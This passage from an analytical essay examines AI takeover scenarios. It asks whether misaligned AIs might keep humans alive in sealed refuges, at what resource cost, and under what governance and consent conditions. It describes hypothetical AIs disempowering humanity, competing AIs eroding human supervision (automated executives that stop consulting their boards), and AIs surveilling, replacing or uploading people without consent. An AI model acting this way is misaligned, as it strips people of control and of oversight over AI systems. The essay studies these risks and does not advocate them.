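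The 800 gigawatts cover only the energy in people's food. Refuges that grow crops under lamps would need about 10 kilowatts per person, or 80 terawatts for everyone, which is still only a two-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. On Arnault's scale, that is four cents, compared with $77 for all of that sunlight.

A gap in the collectors would also be awkward to maintain. According to the supplement, collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth, so the gap would have to keep moving across them, and the infrared they emit would overheat the planet unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. Sealed shelters would avoid both problems, which gives an AI with a weak motive another reason to prefer them.

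The two sides agree more than they appear to. In a follow-up interview with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky accepted that an AI would need to care about people only a very tiny amount to spare them. He and Soares doubt that developers could make an AI care even that much, which Soares considers almost as hard as making it fully share human values.

### Does slight caring mean a slight share?

To explain what "caring a little" means, a commenter on Greenblatt's post imagines someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. That person buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI could slightly prefer a living Earth to a dead one and still choose an extra galaxy over either.

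Greenblatt replies that he means another kind of caring, in which the AI would give up perhaps a billionth of whatever it owned to keep people alive, even after learning how many stars it could get with that billionth instead. He finds this natural because people often behave that way. He says even someone who tries to do the most good overall probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. A second commenter thinks this indifference to scale is a human quirk that a highly capable AI would lack.

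The reader with the lower odds imagines an AI that counts killing one person as a loss of 1 point and gaining a star as worth 1,000 points. To this AI, eight billion lives are worth as much as eight million stars. The reader thinks it would slow its expansion to spare people, but by Ord's figures it would accept a delay of only about 20 minutes. An AI that set aside a billionth of its resources for people could wait five years.

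Human behaviour gives Greenblatt's side some support. Christiano calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature, honouring gods they don't believe in and treating fictional characters well. AIs trained on human writing might pick up similar habits. But Soares points out that people who want to preserve nature might also change it to suit their tastes, for example to stop wild animals suffering. An AI that cared about something resembling humans might similarly replace them with a version it liked better. People would be safer with an AI that respected existing people's wishes than with one that merely liked having humans around.

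### Whether supporting people would lose a race

Greenblatt's estimate applies to AIs acting together. The same one-month delay can set a single AI back much more if its competitors keep growing. If industry doubles every year, an AI that pauses alone for a month ends up about 6 percent smaller than it would have been. If industry doubles every month, it ends up half the size. Christiano considers this kind of conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, while Soares expects one AI to win too quickly for a long struggle over resources.

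In 2021, in the comments under Critch's production web story, Christiano and Critch had already argued about the cost of supporting people. Christiano imagined saving 95 percent of his income and spending the rest on human needs, while the average owner saved and reinvested 99 percent. He said his share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

That is a little too pessimistic if everyone earns the same return and wealth grows in proportion to the income saved. The part of his original share that he keeps is then

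10,000^(−(0.99 − 0.95)/0.99) ≈ 0.69

so he loses 31 percent. If people instead spent 5 percent of all their wealth, rather than of their income, each time the economy doubled, while others spent 1 percent, he would lose 42 percent. The table uses the first version.

| Saved, against an average of 99% | Share kept after 10,000-fold growth | After trillion-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 91% | 76% |
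| 95% | 69% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.0001% |

The example assumes that people's needs take a constant share of income however rich their supporters become. For a refuge of fixed size, the cost is roughly constant instead. If the supporters' wealth W₀ earns a return r and upkeep costs c a year, then in the long run they lose a share of

c ÷ (r × W₀)

which is simply the upkeep divided by their income at the start. If the refuge takes 4 percent of their first year's income, they end up 4 percent smaller, no matter how long the race lasts. If it takes all of that income, they never grow.

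Both calculations assume that property is secure and that large owners earn no better returns than small ones. Christiano himself expects war to shift resources much faster than differences in saving would.

Critch agreed that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run but thought small disadvantages early in a race could add up. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group inside one of them starts to put efficiency first, too gradually for either culture's leaders to step in. That group makes its culture more productive, and the other culture has to copy it to keep up. Christiano asked why people who cared about humans couldn't invest just as heavily and compete just as well. Critch answered that they could most easily gain influence by investing in the ruthless firms or copying them, and that firms with simple, shared goals would cooperate more easily.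 Christiano was not convinced, because a firm that gave its discoveries to rivals would lose money.

Christiano's argument is stronger if the burden is supplying people with food, air and power. Critch's strongest example concerns the burden of human supervision. Company boards let their automated chief executives stop checking decisions with them because the meetings slow the company down. This burden grows as machines get faster, whereas a person's need for oxygen stays the same. Competition could therefore leave people alive and well supplied but with no say in how the economy runs.

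### What a small share of industry could pay for

Suppose human-friendly AIs control 1 percent of the world's industry, and with it 0.2 terawatts of the 20 the world uses. The next table compares this with the power refuges of different sizes would need at 10 kilowatts per person. Energy serves here as a rough stand-in for resources in general.

| People sheltered | Power needed | Share of the AIs' power today | After 1,000-fold growth |
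|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 megawatt | 0.0005% | Negligible |
| 1 million | 10 gigawatts | 5% | 0.005% |
| 100 million | 1 terawatt | 5 times all of it | 0.5% |
| 8 billion | 80 terawatts | 400 times all of it | 40% |

The AIs could support a refuge for a million people almost at once, though building it would take additional resources. A refuge for everyone would require industry to grow about a thousandfold first, and if that industry were all on Earth, its heat would be about enough to start evaporating the oceans. Food from bacteria could cut the power needed to about 2 kilowatts per person, which would reduce the share of available power needed for eight billion people from 40 percent to 8 percent. But the AIs would still have to build most of the shelters before they could easily spare the resources.

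Protecting the whole surface would be much harder, because the other 99 percent of industry would have to slow down or move into space. If industry doubles every year and the change delays the rivals by one year, they would be half as large at any later date as they would otherwise have been. Compensating them would take about half of the world's industry. The human-friendly AIs own only 1 percent, so they could not pay for the change, and threats would not work either.

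Rivals would have to give up much less for a shelter. A million people with 200 cubic metres each would fit in an underground cube less than 600 metres on a side, and other AIs could easily build around it. The shelter's supporters can therefore afford it without controlling the surface if their early income is well above the upkeep and rivals lose almost nothing by avoiding the site. They can no longer afford it if rivals attack, because fragile humans are an easy target and the cost of defending them has no fixed limit.

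Cooperation would change these figures greatly. If all the AIs contributed in proportion to their size, sheltering everyone after industry had grown a hundredfold would take 4 percent of their power. At that stage, industrial heat alone would have warmed the planet by only about a degree.

### Why cheap shelter makes Earth easier to lose

People are more likely to survive if sheltering them takes few resources, since even weakly motivated AIs or allies with little to spare could do it. It also removes a reason to protect the Earth. An AI that cared about people at all would have to preserve a healthy planet if they could live nowhere else, but if it can keep them alive in a sealed building, it can satisfy the same concern and still use up everything outside.

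AIs might use even fewer resources by storing data about people instead of sheltering them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that AIs will keep humanity going on a tiny part of the available resources. In the comments, its author suggests that scanning everyone and rebuilding them later might take the fewest resources. An AI determined to use as little as possible could skip the scans and restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives, but everyone now alive would die. Aliens who wanted to buy humans might also accept stored copies.

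Human leaders could make the same trade. A government under pressure to let its factories grow might agree more readily if it had a refuge ready, especially if its own members had places in it. Shareholders who expected to be safe would have less reason to stop a profitable company from ruining the air. Building a refuge could instead alarm people into acting sooner, but that is less likely if the builders keep it secret, as they might have to for its safety. The danger would be smaller if the people who set limits on industry had no better chance of a place than anyone else.

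### Who would get in

A refuge with room for a million people could admit one person in 8,000. Selling places would raise money early on, but the buyers might have no useful skills. Choosing only experts would help keep the machines running but leave almost everyone else with no chance. A lottery, like the jury-style draft that Jebari proposes for his refuge, is fairer. The organisers could hold a separate draw for each essential trade, fill the remaining places from the whole population and let winners bring their children.

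Any rule about who gets in would be hard to enforce. The builders would know where the entrance was, and people left outside would have nothing to lose by forcing their way in. Residents would have to refuse their own relatives, or let them in and risk running out of air. The refuge would also have to limit births unless it kept expanding. Human-friendly AIs could reduce all these conflicts by opening small refuges early and adding places as their industry grew, provided the surface stayed liveable long enough.

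### Who would govern, and whether people would be free

Whoever runs the air supply can overrule any elected council. Rivals might also set conditions for leaving a refuge alone. One reason, according to Soares, is that people who have built one superintelligence might build another that could compete with it. A commenter replies that AIs would not need to kill people to prevent this, because several superintelligent guards for each person would take few resources compared with feeding that person.

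Residents would then live under constant surveillance. The guards might forbid advanced computers, or any workshop that could make them, which would conflict with the refuge's need to produce its own spare parts. An AI with an overwhelming lead could be less strict, since nothing people built with a refuge's resources would threaten it.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives an optimistic picture of daily life under such AIs. People treat farm animals badly because they want something from them, whereas a superintelligence would need nothing from humans and gain nothing by making their lives worse. It could give them a very good home with few resources. But residents would never have the resources to become equals of the AIs in charge, and the rest of the universe would belong to someone else.

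How much freedom people had would depend on why the AIs kept them. An AI that respected people's wishes would let them govern themselves. One that found them interesting, or kept them to sell, might run something more like a zoo. People still keep horses in a world of cars because they like them, but the owners decide where the horses live and whether they breed. A commenter under *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free* distinguishes AIs that would let people use a trillionth of the universe's resources as they liked from AIs whose plans for human society would seem about as bad as murder.

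Consent is a particular problem with uploading. Greenblatt counts uploading as death if the person did not agree to it and would still object after thinking it over. The AI would then have to predict what the person would think, and it could be wrong or settle on the answer that suits it. One commenter notes that many religious people might prefer an ordinary death to having their minds copied and traded to aliens. Even explicit consent means little if the person would otherwise suffocate.

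The same is true of a sealed refuge once the surface is gone. The first residents could choose to enter, but their children would be born inside and unable to leave. They could still have meaningful freedoms, such as electing their leaders, refusing medical treatment, deciding whether to have children and learning what was happening outside. Those freedoms would be more secure if residents held the manual controls for their own air and cooling, since they could then refuse an order without risking suffocation, though they would still need the AIs to protect them from everyone else.
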